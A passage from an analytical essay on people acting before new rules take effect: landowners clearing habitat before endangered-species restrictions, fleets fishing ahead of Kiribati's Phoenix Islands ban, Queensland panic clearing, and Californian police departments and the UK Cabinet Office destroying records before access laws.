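List and his colleagues found that development of habitat land sped up right after several events likely to alarm its owners. Their preferred estimate is that owners developed about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Habitat land also lost value when the government published its map, so buyers seem to have expected the restrictions to be costly. Because development sped up after particular announcements, a permanent difference between habitat and other land is a less likely explanation than it was in North Carolina. Much of this land would have become houses anyway, so the owls permanently lost only the land where the restrictions would otherwise have arrived in time to stop the building.

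The sequence was similar in Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city in North Carolina. *Woodpecker Massacre*, a short 2006 article in *Reason* magazine, reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service told residents it had detected woodpeckers nearby and was looking for areas to designate as habitat. Landowners promptly applied for permits to clear their lots and cut down mature pines. Residents reportedly feared that building restrictions would sharply reduce the value of their land. The article is good evidence that landowners knew a designation might be coming and acted before it, but it gives no count of permits and does not compare the rush with an ordinary month. *Reason* also used the case to argue for paying landowners, so it had no particular incentive to cover those who left their trees alone.

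A proposed North Carolina rule set off a much larger rush in 1999. After regulators announced plans to tighten the rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the normal annual area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. The rule would apply whether or not a protected animal moved onto the land, so every owner of undrained wetland faced the same deadline.

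### Keeping biologists out

Somebody has to find the protected species before the Act can restrict an owner. An owner who would rather not clear the land can refuse to let anyone look for it.

In *Landowners' Responses to an Endangered Species Act Listing*, Brook, Zint and De Young (2003) surveyed landowners about the Preble's meadow jumping mouse, a rodent of streamside grasslands in Colorado and Wyoming that the government listed as threatened in 1998. They found that some owners' efforts to make their land unsuitable for the mouse roughly cancelled out other owners' efforts to help it. More than half of respondents had not allowed, or would not allow, a biological survey on their land.

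In the landowner model, refusing a survey lowers the chance of detection without destroying habitat, so the owner keeps both the grassland and the right to develop it. But the refusal also prevents a record from being made, because biologists can't count the mice on land they can't enter. The government then has to judge the state of the species from the remaining properties, which may not be typical.

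A refusal is weak evidence that an owner has something to hide. Many people dislike having officials on their land and may refuse for that reason, whether or not they have seen mice there. An owner may also not know whether any mice are there. By refusing, such an owner avoids a potentially expensive discovery, as does a firm that declines to test its product.

Owners behaved differently around Austin, Texas, where the golden-cheeked warbler nests in old juniper woodland. The government listed the warbler as endangered in 1990, and hundreds of landowners had their property surveyed. If the land was unsuitable for the bird, the owner could get a "bird letter" from the Fish and Wildlife Service saying so. Lueck and Michael, drawing on a 1995 book by Charles Mann and Mark Plummer, report that a letter could add as much as 25% to a property's value, which gave owners a financial reason to have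 their land surveyed.

Like the voluntary disclosure of product tests, this tempts people to improve the result in advance. Other owners near Austin destroyed juniper woodland to escape regulation. Outsiders know this partly because the authorities caught some of them and partly because members of the environmental group Earth First! trespassed on private land to collect evidence. Lueck and Michael consider the evidence fairly clear but not systematic, and it probably misses owners who cleared small areas behind locked gates.

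### Whether these cases are isolated

Some researchers think early destruction is limited to a few well-known cases, too rare to justify rethinking the Act. Lueck and Michael name the biologist Robert McFarlane and the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski among them. The North Carolina figures give this view some support. Even by the highest estimate, early felling removed less than 2% of the suitable forest in the southern coastal plain, and it was negligible where woodpeckers were scarce. A 50-year-old stand surrounded by 171 colonies still had about an even chance of surviving the study period.

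Evidence from neighbouring South Carolina supports the same conclusion. A study of woodpecker declines there between 1977 and 1989 attributed 33% to hardwood trees invading the pine forest, 27% to Hurricane Hugo and 21% to all timber harvesting, of which early felling can have been only a part.

The effect was also likely to appear with the woodpecker because its habitat was valuable as timber and easy to remove, and the bird's location was well known. Lueck and Michael caution against assuming the same response for species that are harder to avoid or whose habitat is more widely scattered.

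But counting clear-cuts misses slower ways of removing habitat. Hardwoods invade a pine forest when nobody burns or clears the undergrowth, so an owner can drive woodpeckers away by doing nothing. Some of the 33% in South Carolina may therefore have been deliberate, but neglect also has many innocent causes, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. The plot data also don't include owners who killed birds and said nothing.

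Pre-emptive habitat destruction by a few owners can also greatly affect a small population. In the Sandhills, the habitat estimated to have been lost would have supported 21 to 67 colonies, when the government's recovery goal was a population of 500. The woodpecker studies therefore suggest that most owners did not destroy habitat in advance, but that the minority who did may still have set back the species where it was most common.

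### The 2026 change to "harm"

In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed to delete the regulatory definition of harm, the basis for restricting changes to habitat on private land. The final rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of “Harm”* (2026), was published in the Federal Register in July 2026 and took effect on 14 September. The agencies now read the Act as forbidding only acts aimed directly and intentionally at a particular animal. They adopted this reading from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in the 1995 case, after a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

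An internal memo from the same day, as reported in Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*, states that altering unoccupied habitat is never a take. This changes little for an owner with empty forest, since felling it was already legal. The change matters more for occupied forest. On the government's reading, an owner may now destroy habitat that woodpeckers are using, provided the act isn't directed at the birds. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying critical habitat, so an owner whose project needs federal approval may face limits.

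The change should reduce early felling, because an owner who expects to be free to fell later has no reason to hurry. In the earlier invented example, the owner felled early at a cost of 15 to avoid an expected loss of 20. If the arrival of woodpeckers no longer restricts felling, the expected loss is zero and the owner waits. The forest stands for longer, but nothing protects it when the trees reach their best age for felling.

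It may also remove owners' reason to sign Safe Harbor agreements, which offer them protection in return for looking after the habitat. Karrigan Börk, a law professor at the University of California, told States Newsroom that owners would not need that protection if they could cut down the trees anyway.

All of this assumes the change will last. Mondaq lists seven lawsuits against it, and in late October 2026 KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026) reported that conservation groups, tribal nations and the attorneys general of 21 states were still suing. An owner who expects the plaintiffs to win is again in an anticipation period, because the restriction may return.

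The incentive to fell early is now strongest for owners who already have woodpeckers, because the old rule stopped them from felling and a restored rule would stop them again. With the values from the same example, such an owner would lose 80 if the restriction returned and the agency enforced it, while felling early costs 15. Felling early is therefore worthwhile if the owner thinks the chance of return and enforcement is above about 19%. An owner whose forest has no woodpeckers would be restricted only if birds arrived and the agency found them, so that owner would need to think the rule's return at least 75% likely.

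However, felling during the lawsuits carries a legal risk. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) gives the challengers' argument that the Act itself, not just the deleted regulation, prohibits harming species by destroying their habitat. If a court agrees, an owner who felled occupied forest after September 2026 might turn out to have broken the law, even though the government said at the time that such felling was allowed.

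## Clearing and fishing before a ban: satellite evidence

Surveyors visited the North Carolina forest plots about every five years, so their records show that an owner felled a stand but not whether it was a month after bad news or three years later. Satellites pass over the same place every few days or weeks, so researchers can compare the date of clearing or fishing with the date of an announcement. Sometimes they can also compare the affected area with a similar one where nobody expected a ban.

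### The rush to fish around the Phoenix Islands

The Pacific nation of Kiribati has a protected area around its Phoenix Islands that is about the size of California. At first the government banned fishing in only a small part of it. On 16 June 2014, President Anote Tong announced that all commercial fishing there would end on 1 January 2015 (Howard, 2014, *Pacific Nation Bans Fishing in One of World's Largest Marine Parks*).

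McDermott and colleagues checked whether boats had rushed in to fish before the ban. They used data from Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels by satellite and uses software to classify their movements as fishing or not. They calculated daily fishing hours per 1,000 square kilometres from January 2012 to December 2016.

The researchers started the anticipation period on 1 September 2013, the date of the earliest mention of a full closure they could find through Google. The period is therefore 16 months long, and the president's announcement came more than halfway through it.

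The comparison area was the waters around the Line and Gilbert Islands, Kiribati's other two island chains. The same government manages these waters, and boats there mostly fish for the same kinds of tuna. The waters are also 500 to 1,000 kilometres from the Phoenix Islands, so a rush in one area was less likely to affect fishing in the other.

Without a comparison area, an increase in tracking could be mistaken for a rush to fish. If more boats had started carrying tracking devices in 2014, recorded fishing would have risen everywhere. The difference-in-differences method removes changes that affect both areas equally. In an invented example, boats fish for 100 hours a week in each area before the news, then for 253 hours in the future reserve and 110 in the comparison area afterwards. Fishing in the future reserve would presumably have risen to 110 hours without the news, so the news accounts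 for the other 143 hours, an increase of 130% over those 110 hours.

This reasoning works only if fishing in the two areas would have changed in the same way without the news. Nobody can check that directly, but the two trends were nearly identical from January 2012 to August 2013. Fishing then rose in the future reserve and stayed level in the comparison area. The increase was 130%, as in the example. Fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero once the ban began.

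McDermott and colleagues calculate that the extra fishing equalled all the fishing that the ban prevented in its first 18 months. A rough check gives a similar total of about 21 months' worth, assuming that boats did an extra 1.3 months' worth of normal fishing in each of 16 months. The study's 18-month figure comes from curves that let the amount of fishing vary over time.

It is surprising that boats could fish so much more. Unlike a forest owner, who still has the trees after waiting, a captain who holds back leaves the fish to competitors, so boats should already have been fishing as much as was profitable. McDermott and colleagues suggest that these waters were not fully open to all boats. Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days to some of the boats, and some fleets knew the area better than others. Fleets increased their fishing roughly in proportion to what they already did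 there, and South Korean vessels fished the most both before and after September 2013. This fits the idea that established fleets had something to lose, but the researchers offer it only as speculation.

### Other explanations for the rush

McDermott and colleagues inferred captains' expectations from their behaviour. The gap between the two areas became statistically significant in late 2013, about half a year before the president's announcement. Fleets may well have heard about the closure early, since they bought their licences from the government planning it, but something else might have drawn them in.

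The most obvious possibility is that more tuna had moved into the area. The researchers lacked detailed enough data on fish stocks, so they used sea surface temperature, which affects where fish gather. Allowing for temperature and the time of year did not change the result. Prices are an unlikely explanation because boats from both areas sold the same species on the same world markets. The researchers could still have missed a local change in the tuna unrelated to surface temperature.

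The study also covers only one reserve, so studies of other reserves would have to find similar results before anyone could treat 130% as typical. McDermott and colleagues think the study may understate the effect, because the weaker protection introduced in 2008 could have set off an earlier rush to fish. That is possible, but their data begin in 2012, too late to show it.

They nevertheless used the figure to estimate what would happen if governments announced enough new reserves to bring the protected share of every major fishing region to 30%. They assumed that fishing would surge by 130% in the part of each region due to close. A region with 5% of its waters protected would have to close another 25%, so its total fishing would rise by 0.25 × 130%, or about 33%. They estimated that the share of the world's fisheries where boats catch more than is sustainable would temporarily rise from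 65% to 72%.

McDermott and colleagues call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and acknowledge that the effect may depend on how each fishery is managed. The same effect in every ocean at once would also require many more boats or much longer hours at sea, because vessels couldn't come from elsewhere as they can for a single reserve.

### The reserve reopens

Kiribati later reversed the ban. Taipei Times (2021) reported in November 2021 that the government was defending a plan to reopen the area, and tuna fishing was to resume in January 2023, according to Undercurrent News' *Kiribati reopens vast area to tuna fishing* (2023). The closure had worried the government from the start because fishing licences bring in more than 70% of its revenue, according to PINA's *Government of Kiribati lifts closure of Phoenix Islands Protected Area*. By October 2025, most of the area had lost its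 protected status (IUCN, *Phoenix Islands Protected Area*, 2025).

McDermott and colleagues argued that the reserve was still worthwhile because the ban had already outlasted the year and a half needed to make up for the rush. The ban lasted about eight years in all, but the government decided to reopen the area after a study found that the closure had made a negligible difference to skipjack and bigeye tuna. If that is right, the 16 months of extra fishing probably did those species little lasting harm either. McDermott and colleagues measured only how long boats fished, not how many fish were left.

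### Panic clearing in Queensland

Queensland, a state in north-eastern Australia, long encouraged its farmers to clear as much land as possible. At the end of 1999 its parliament passed the Vegetation Management Act, which restricted the clearing of old-growth native ("remnant") vegetation on private land. Most of the Act did not take effect until September 2000 because of a dispute over compensation for landholders, so landholders had roughly nine months' notice of the new restrictions.

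Clearing surged across the state in 1999–2000 and again in 2002–03, and Australians came to call this "panic clearing". The timing of the first surge fits the name, because the state's annual clearing figures run from July to June and all of 1999–2000 fell before the Act took effect. The second surge is harder to interpret. It came before a 2003 freeze on new applications for clearing permits, but the government imposed the freeze without warning. Landholders can't have been rushing to clear land before that particular freeze, though they may have expected tighter rules of some kind.

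Simmons, Law and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial and temporal patterns of land clearing during policy change*, used satellite records from 1988 to 2015 to study where landholders cleared as well as how much. They found signs of panic clearing that differed by region. Simmons's doctoral thesis (2020), *Illuminating the biophysical, political, and cultural dimensions of tree clearing*, presents the same research in more detail. Of the four regions it examines, only the land draining towards the Great Barrier Reef shows the statewide peak of 2000.

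Simmons suggests that landholders in each region faced different limits. The Brigalow Belt South, a heavily cleared grazing region, had little good land left to clear, and landholders there kept choosing similar kinds of land after the Act passed. The Reef catchment had more uncleared vegetation, so landholders' choices depended more on what the law allowed. In Cape York, in the far north, clearing of remnant vegetation roughly quadrupled over the period from a very low base. Much of the later clearing there was for mining, which the Act did not restrict.

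In the Brigalow Belt, landholders sharply increased their clearing for new pasture in the run-up to the 2012 election, which brought in a government that relaxed the rules. Panic clearing doesn't explain the increase, because anyone who expected looser rules had a reason to wait, as oil owners do in the green paradox when they expect better prices later.

In most regions, landholders in 1999–2000 cleared the same kinds of places as in earlier years. Simmons hypothesizes from this that many of them were carrying out existing plans early and that unplanned clearing followed later, though satellite images don't show landholders' plans. If he is right, some of the forest lost in the first surge would have been cleared within a few years anyway, unless the Act had stopped it.

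### Separating the law from rainfall and prices

Farmers also clear more land when food prices are high, and rain can give them the grass and money to expand their pastures. To separate these influences from the effect of the law, Simmons built a statistical model of forest cover from 1991 to 2014. It divides the state into one-kilometre squares and relates the forest in each to rainfall, temperature, food prices and distance from protected areas. It also accounts for the state's ban on large-scale clearing, which was in force from 2007.

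The model has a separate variable for policy uncertainty, which marks roughly the year before and the year after each of six major changes in the law. Forest cover was lower in these years than the other factors would predict, and higher while the ban was in force. For remnant forest across the state, the drop associated with uncertainty was almost four-fifths as large as the gain associated with the ban.

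In a second analysis, Simmons estimated how much remnant forest the ban had saved by 2014, compared with a projection without the ban. The estimate was about 19,000 square kilometres when he allowed for policy uncertainty and about 6,500 when he did not. The smaller estimate was not statistically significant. He concludes that the uncertainty had offset most of the ban's benefit to remnant forest.

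This conclusion should be treated cautiously because Simmons's measure of uncertainty includes the year after each change, when people were no longer acting in advance, and the relaxation of the rules in 2013. Landholders who cleared to beat a ban and those who cleared because the rules had been relaxed would both add to the measured effect of uncertainty.

The model also has less data than its more than 22 million observations suggest, because every square has the same value for policy uncertainty in a given year. In effect, Simmons was comparing 17 years, and fewer for remnant forest. The uncertainty affected all of Queensland, so he had no comparison area like the Line and Gilbert Islands. The national forest maps he used are also patchy for the period of the first surge. *Quantitative evaluation of regulatory policies for reducing deforestation* (2019) explains that they provide annual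 figures only from 2005 and group earlier years together.

Finally, the estimated savings are very large. Queensland lost about 13,100 square kilometres of remnant forest outside protected areas between 1998 and 2014. The ban could have saved 19,000 square kilometres in eight of those years only if clearing would otherwise have accelerated dramatically. The size of the effect is therefore less credible than its direction.

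### Panic or habit?

Simmons also studied the Brigalow Belt South using a different method. He matched patches of remnant trees with patches of other trees on similar land, accounting for factors such as slope, remoteness and drought. The Act protected only the remnant trees, so the others could indicate what would have happened without it.

Between 1997 and 1999, before the Act, landholders cleared remnant trees on freehold land at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the matching trees. They may have panicked and rushed to remove trees that the law was about to protect. Or they may always have preferred to clear old growth, perhaps because their existing pasture was worn out.

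The estimated effect of the Act depends on which explanation is right. If the difference was entirely panic, the Act saved nothing and may have increased the loss of remnant forest by about 400 hectares, though that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the difference was habit, the Act saved about 17,700 hectares by 2016, which is still less than 5% of the roughly 371,000 hectares of remnant forest that landholders cleared in the region after the Act passed.

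Satellite data can't establish whether landholders cleared land early to avoid a ban, because the earliest map of remnant vegetation dates from 1997. The state had already tightened the rules for leased land in 1994, so landholders may have been expecting further restrictions by 1997. Simmons therefore had no data on how much they cleared before they had a reason to hurry.

Drought makes the law's effect even harder to measure. University of Queensland's *Queensland deforestation policy failing to meet expectations* (2018), a summary of this research, notes that people often cite the large fall in remnant clearing between 2006 and 2011 as evidence that the Act worked. After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that the Act had made very little difference in those years, probably because the drought had already reduced clearing.

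### North Carolina's drained wetlands

Lueck and Michael cite a second-hand newspaper figure for the 1999 rush to drain North Carolina's wetlands after the state announced tighter rules. The rush looks like a clearer case of panic, but no satellite record or comparison area supports the figure, and official documents suggest a different sequence of events.

Developers had another reason to drain wetlands at the time. Hershner's *Tulloch Ditching* describes how a lawsuit over a plan to drain 700 acres in North Carolina led the federal government to require permits for more kinds of ditching. After a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 1998, developers could drain wetlands without a federal permit if they were careful about where they put the soil. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, said it had been "open season on wetlands" since the decision. It estimated that developers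 had drained thousands of acres in North Carolina and Virginia, but said nobody would ever know the precise number.

The North Carolina Division of Water Quality also said that the recent draining of thousands of acres had forced it to reconsider whether such drainage broke state rules. By the agency's account, much of the draining came before the new policy and prompted it. The agency's *Wetlands Draining Policy* (1999) made new ditching a violation after 1 March 1999 and exempted ditches dug before October 1998.

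Both accounts could be partly true, since developers may have started draining because of the court decision and then hurried when they heard that the state was about to act. Monthly figures for the area drained would show whether the pace rose again after the state's announcement. Without those figures, the episode is good evidence that many owners drained wetlands while they could, but weak evidence that the coming rule caused the rush.

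### Why deleted files leave no comparable record

Satellite records can show when people cleared land or fished, and how much, but not why a particular person did so. A captain who had heard about the closure of the Phoenix Islands and one who followed other boats would leave similar tracks. An investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a message from the fleet's owner or an interview with the crew.

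Satellite records also have gaps. In the Brazilian Amazon, clouds block the satellites that the government uses to detect forest clearing. *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (2026) uses this cloud cover to study law enforcement, since officials are less able to act on clearing they can't see. Landowners can't control these gaps in the way that an organisation that destroys its files can often control what evidence of them remains.

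Outsiders had been collecting satellite images of Queensland for years before anyone asked about panic clearing, and the images included farms whose owners left their trees alone. To study shredding in the same way, someone outside the government would have to count the files in every office at regular intervals, including offices that an access law would not cover, and start before anyone proposed the law. In practice, the organisation that did the shredding usually owns the catalogue, the disposal log and the backup copies. Public web pages are a partial exception because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many of them, but an access law mostly concerns records that were never public.

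## Public bodies that destroyed records before an access law: case reports

City departments in California normally ask the council for permission before they destroy old files. Council agendas are public, so there is dated evidence of what several cities shredded in 2018, in the months before a state law opened police misconduct files to the public. Less than two weeks before the Freedom of Information Act took effect in Britain, the Cabinet Office told staff to delete old emails.

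### The law that opened police files

Californian police had destroyed files before to keep outsiders from reading them. When defence lawyers started requesting officers' personnel files in the 1970s, the police in Los Angeles got rid of over four tons of them, which led to the collapse of more than a hundred criminal cases. The Los Angeles Times (2018) recounts that the state legislature then required police to preserve such records but, with the support of police unions, let the public see very little of them.

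The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1421* (SB 1421, 2018) partly reversed this. The governor signed it on 30 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. It opened records of officers shooting at people and of force that caused death or great bodily injury. It also opened records of sexual assault and dishonesty by officers, but only if the finding was "sustained", meaning the investigating body had made a final decision that the officer broke the law or department policy.

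SB 1421 did not change how long police had to keep records. The existing minimum for records of shootings and complaints was five years, and many cities had chosen to keep files much longer.

In late 2018 it was also unclear whether the law applied retroactively. A city that shredded its old files that December would have none to release even if the law covered them. The law's author, Senator Nancy Skinner, said that it did, while a police union in San Bernardino County asked the state's supreme court to limit it to new cases. An appeals court rejected a similar argument from other unions in March 2019.

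### Inglewood

Inglewood is a city of about 100,000 people next to Los Angeles. On 11 December 2018 its council allowed the police to destroy more than 100 case files on shootings, other uses of force and internal investigations, some dating back to 1991. According to *New Calif. Law Requires Documents On Police Shootings Be Made Public* (Stoltze, 2019), the police chief had written in a memo that the department no longer needed the files and had no legal duty to keep them. In its resolution, the council called the files obsolete and said they took up valuable space.

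Until December 2018, Inglewood required its police to keep shooting files for 25 years after an investigation closed. The council then cut this to five years, according to a lawsuit described by The LA Local (2025). Under the old rule, the department could have destroyed only files from investigations that closed before December 1993.

The mayor, James Butts, a former police chief of another city, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "ridiculous" to think the city had timed the destruction to get ahead of the access law, and that cities routinely destroy old records. The 25-year rule dated from 2010, when Inglewood was trying to regain public trust after a series of police shootings. Butts said it had become a burden because it applied whenever an officer fired a weapon, even at a charging dog. The lawsuits over the more serious cases had ended. He also said he had no reason to fear embarrassment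 because he had joined the city government only in 2011.

Neither the resolution nor the staff report mentions SB 1421. Techdirt's *California Town OKs Destruction Of Police Shooting Records* (2018) notes that the city's website had no minutes or recording of the decision, and that the council also approved destroying use-of-force reports from 2015 and 2016. Reports two or three years old don't sound obsolete, though the city may have had a shorter retention period for routine ones.

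Stoltze reported that Inglewood had acted legally. The city kept its most recent shooting files, as state law required, including the file on Kisha Michael, whom its police had shot dead in 2016. Her twin sister, Trisha Shanklin, later joined the lawsuit against the city.

### Long Beach, Fremont and Hayward

On 18 December 2018, the Long Beach city council let its police destroy internal affairs files from 1978 to 2001. A week earlier, it had shortened the retention period for sustained complaints from indefinite to five years. In FORTHE's *Trove of LBPD Records Destroyed Weeks Before New State Transparency Law*, police commander Erik Herzog said that a consultant had recommended the new schedule in 2017 as part of a citywide review, that the department wanted the space, and that SB 1421, the state transparency law, "happened to come up" along the way.

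Herzog also said the files included no investigations of shootings or deaths in custody. They probably included complaints about lesser force, and he could not rule out cases of sexual assault or lying. Nobody can check this because the department kept no tally of what it destroyed.

FORTHE compared the request with earlier ones and found that the department had generally destroyed its internal investigation files twice a year, six months' worth at a time. At that rate, 23 years of files would have taken 46 rounds. The request was the most far-reaching in at least eight years. Herzog replied that the department had historically been bad at clearing out records.

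KQED's *Fremont Destroyed Decades of Police Misconduct Records* (2019) reports that Fremont, a city near San Francisco, destroyed six batches of police files between June and December 2018. The files dated from 1971 to 2016. The legislature did not pass SB 1421 until August 2018, so the city destroyed the first files while the bill could still have failed.

The batches included tapes and papers on internal investigations and dismissals, and a case from 2006 to 2008 that led to 11 disciplinary orders. They also included 11 boxes from the board that first reviews shootings and other serious incidents. Some of the files would probably have stayed secret anyway, such as a 2012 false-arrest complaint in which the investigation exonerated the officer. KQED could not establish whether Fremont had destroyed any full investigation of a shooting.

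At a November meeting, Fremont's council also cut the retention period for shooting investigations from 25 years to 10 and for vehicle pursuits from five years to three. Police had been required to keep discrimination and harassment charges indefinitely, and the council reduced that to five years. The city attorney, city manager, mayor and police did not answer KQED's questions. KQED found no evidence that the city had broken state law or its own policies.

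In Hayward, a neighbouring city, the police union asked the department to change its schedule so that it could purge misconduct and force records sooner. KQED obtained notes of a December meeting between the union and police officials, which show that the union made the request because of SB 1421. The chief, Mark Koller, wrote in an email that he had decided against the change "in the support of transparency".

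A later KQED report adds Downey and Morgan Hill to the cities that Skinner named for destroying records. Both cities said they had followed their retention schedules.

### Applying the test of motive

The table applies the four parts of the test to each city.

| City | Knowledge of the law | Departure from practice | Selection | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inglewood | Very likely, but no document from before the vote proves it | Clear: 25 years cut to 5 | Some: the files matched the law's subjects, but the city kept recent shootings | Space and paperwork, which explain only part of it |
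| Long Beach | Very likely | Clear: 23 years of files at once | Little sign: police say they left out shootings | A consultant's advice from 2017 |
| Fremont | Likely, since the bill was already before the legislature | Clear for the schedule, uncertain for the shredding | Little sign: some files fell outside the law | None offered |
| Hayward | Proven by meeting notes | None, because the chief refused | None | None needed |

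The best evidence of motive comes from Hayward, where the police destroyed nothing. People inside the department saw faster purging as a way around California's SB 1421 and said so in a meeting with their managers. This makes it more likely that people in other departments thought the same, but it can't show what Inglewood's chief intended.

Senior officers very likely knew about the bill, because police unions and the California Police Chiefs Association had opposed it.

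Inglewood's explanation is the weakest of those given. If the problem was that the 25-year rule covered shots fired at dogs, the council could have exempted those cases and kept the files on people whom officers had killed or wounded. The shortage of space may have been real, but the city had had the rule for eight years and changed it three weeks before the files became public.

Long Beach has a better case. If the consultant did recommend a five-year schedule in 2017, the plan predates SB 1421's passage by at least eight months. Leaving out shootings would also have been a strange choice for a department trying to hide its worst cases. However, the advice explains the new schedule better than the hurry to use it. The most useful missing document would be a dated copy of the consultant's report, with any timetable it set.

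The evidence that Fremont destroyed records because of SB 1421 is mixed. The law did not open pursuit records or discrimination charges, so the November changes look partly like a general cleanup of the schedule. KQED found few other Bay Area cities that had purged police files as aggressively, but that finding does not compare Fremont with its own earlier years. If Fremont destroyed similar batches in 2016 and 2017, the case against it is very weak.

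### A second law and a second order

Three years later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 16* (2021), or SB 16, opened more kinds of record to the public, including sustained findings of excessive force, of prejudice or discrimination, and of unlawful arrests and searches. An officer's resignation before an investigation ended no longer kept the file closed.

Under new retention terms in SB 16, police must keep complaints and related reports and findings for at least five years if the investigation did not sustain the complaint and at least 15 years if it did. They may not destroy a record while they are processing a request for it or a dispute over its release continues. The terms cover complaints and reports "currently in the possession" of the department. The law firm LCW takes this to mean that the periods restart on 1 January 2022, however old the file. On that reading, police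 who still held a sustained complaint from 2005 on that date would have to keep it until 2037.

SB 16 may leave a gap because it still ties its retention periods to complaints. Fremont had read the earlier statute as protecting only records of investigations that began with a citizen's complaint, and allowed its police to destroy, after two years, records of investigations they had started themselves. A city could try the same argument under SB 16.

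The governor signed SB 16 on 30 September 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022, a three-month gap like the one in 2018. On 14 December, Inglewood's council authorised another purge. It covered administrative investigations up to the end of 2016, and use-of-force reports and reviews of pursuits and collisions up to the end of 2019. The police chief, Mark Fronterotta, wrote that the law no longer required the department to keep the records and that they were not needed for any pending litigation.

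The city's knowledge is easier to establish for the second purge, since it had already faced protests over the same timing in 2018. But it is less clear that this purge departed from normal practice, because it broadly followed the schedule. Investigations from 2016 were reaching the five-year limit that the council had adopted in 2018.

### Why an open request mattered

In December 2018 the public had no right to see the files, so there was no pending request for the shredding to defeat. By December 2021 two requests had been pending for almost three years. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, had asked Inglewood for use-of-force and misconduct records on 1 January 2019, the day SB 1421 took effect. Six days later, Shanklin had asked for the file on her sister's death.

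Two days after the council's vote, a lawyer for the ACLU wrote to the city demanding that it keep the records. The letter included the police department's replies to the ACLU's earlier request (Kreilkamp, 2021). In March 2019 an officer had asked for time to review the files, and in January 2020 he said he hoped to have the information in two to four weeks, but the department had still produced nothing when the lawyer wrote.

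Kreilkamp pointed out that the council's own resolution allowed the chief to keep files needed for pending legal action. He also cited an instruction from California's attorney general, sent to every police agency on 3 January 2019, to preserve all records that SB 1421 might make public. Inglewood's council had released its files for shredding three weeks before that instruction.

The ACLU sued on 23 December. Five days later, Judge David Cowan temporarily barred the city from destroying the records (Los Angeles Times, *Days before new law, court blocks Inglewood from destroying police disciplinary records*, 2021). The city argued that it could withhold some files for now because investigations were still open. For example, it cited the killing of Kisha Michael, in which the district attorney had not yet decided whether to charge the officers. That argument is hard to reconcile with the purge,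 whose date range appears to include the same case.

The order did not decide whether the purge would have been illegal, but it kept the records intact past 1 January, when SB 16 itself barred their destruction. A longer injunction followed, according to the ACLU of Southern California's case summary, *ACLU SoCal v. Inglewood*.

A records request made a similar difference in Santa Ana in January 2019. The police had asked the council for permission to destroy use-of-force, dog-bite and misconduct files from 2012, plus files on shootings and deaths in custody from 2009 to 2012. The acting city manager took the item off the agenda. In *Proposed Destruction of Records of the Santa Ana Police Department* (2019), the ACLU of Southern California threatened to go to court if the item returned, because the group had filed a request on 1 January. It also pointed out that the police wanted to destroy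 several years of shooting files at once, which didn't look like a regular annual clear-out.

A request under California's general access law, the Public Records Act, now seems to protect records less than the ACLU argued in these letters. In January 2026 the state's supreme court decided a case about police body-camera footage in the city of Gilroy, which had destroyed older recordings under a one-year retention rule. According to AALRR's *California Supreme Court Holds Public Agencies May Be Held Liable* (2026), the court held that the Act is not a retention law and creates no separate duty to preserve records. Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Declaratory Relief* (2026) describes the holding more narrowly, as concerning records that an agency has already withheld as exempt. On either account, SB 16's ban on destroying requested police files matters more than it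 seemed to in 2021, and people who request other kinds of records may have no equivalent protection.

### What the courts decided about Inglewood

The lawsuit soon became a dispute about access to the surviving records. On 21 July 2023, Judge Curtis Kin granted the ACLU's petition for those records, writing that the city had "set forth no valid grounds" for refusing (Hey SoCal, *Judge grants ACLU’s request for Inglewood police records*, 2023).

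On 20 November 2025, Judge Gary Tanaka of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on the remaining claims in *American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California vs Inglewood Police Department*. He found that the police had systematically violated the Public Records Act by missing deadlines, releasing incomplete files and giving some requesters nothing. They had occasionally failed to make a reasonable search before replying that no records existed, and evidence later emerged that the records did exist.

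Tanaka made no finding about the 2018 destruction or the attempted purge in 2021. ACLU of Southern California (2025) mentioned both as background when announcing the ruling. The judgment shows that Inglewood was reluctant to release records after the law applied, which makes an evasive motive in 2018 somewhat more plausible. But that evidence concerns a later period, and poor staffing explains some of the reluctance, since Tanaka also found that the city lacked adequate staff and policies for handling requests. Butts told The LA Local that there may have been "wires crossed" between requesters and the police department's records specialist.

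The false "no records" replies also show how an earlier purge can help an agency later. Inglewood was known to have shredded old files, so requesters had little reason to doubt a reply that a file no longer existed.

Tanaka had ordered the city to post its police records online for three years. In 2026 another judge, Amy Carter, dropped that requirement, ruling that only the legislature could impose it. The city must still pay the ACLU's and Shanklin's legal fees (The LA Local (2026)).

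### Three-month email in Whitehall

The British parliament passed the Freedom of Information Act in 2000, but the public could not use it until January 2005. Public bodies therefore had more than four years' notice. The Act covered any information they still held, whatever its age.

On 20 December 2004 the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, told its roughly 2,000 staff to delete emails more than three months old. Many officials received around 100 emails a day. Staff were to print and file anything that might need disclosing, but nobody would check what they deleted, according to the NZ Herald.

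A spokeswoman denied that the instruction had anything to do with the new law and said that storing useless old records wasted taxpayers' money. The Register's *Destroy your old emails for Xmas, UK gov tells civil servants* also reports the official arguments that full inboxes were overloading the computer systems and that important emails would survive because officials usually copied them to several people. The Register pointed out that an email more than 18 months old had helped bring down the home secretary, David Blunkett, the week before.

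Phil Boyd, the assistant information commissioner, objected that the department was choosing what to delete by age rather than content. Previously, emails were kept until somebody deleted them. Under the new rule they would be deleted unless somebody thought them worth printing, so the department could lose a record without anyone deciding to destroy it.

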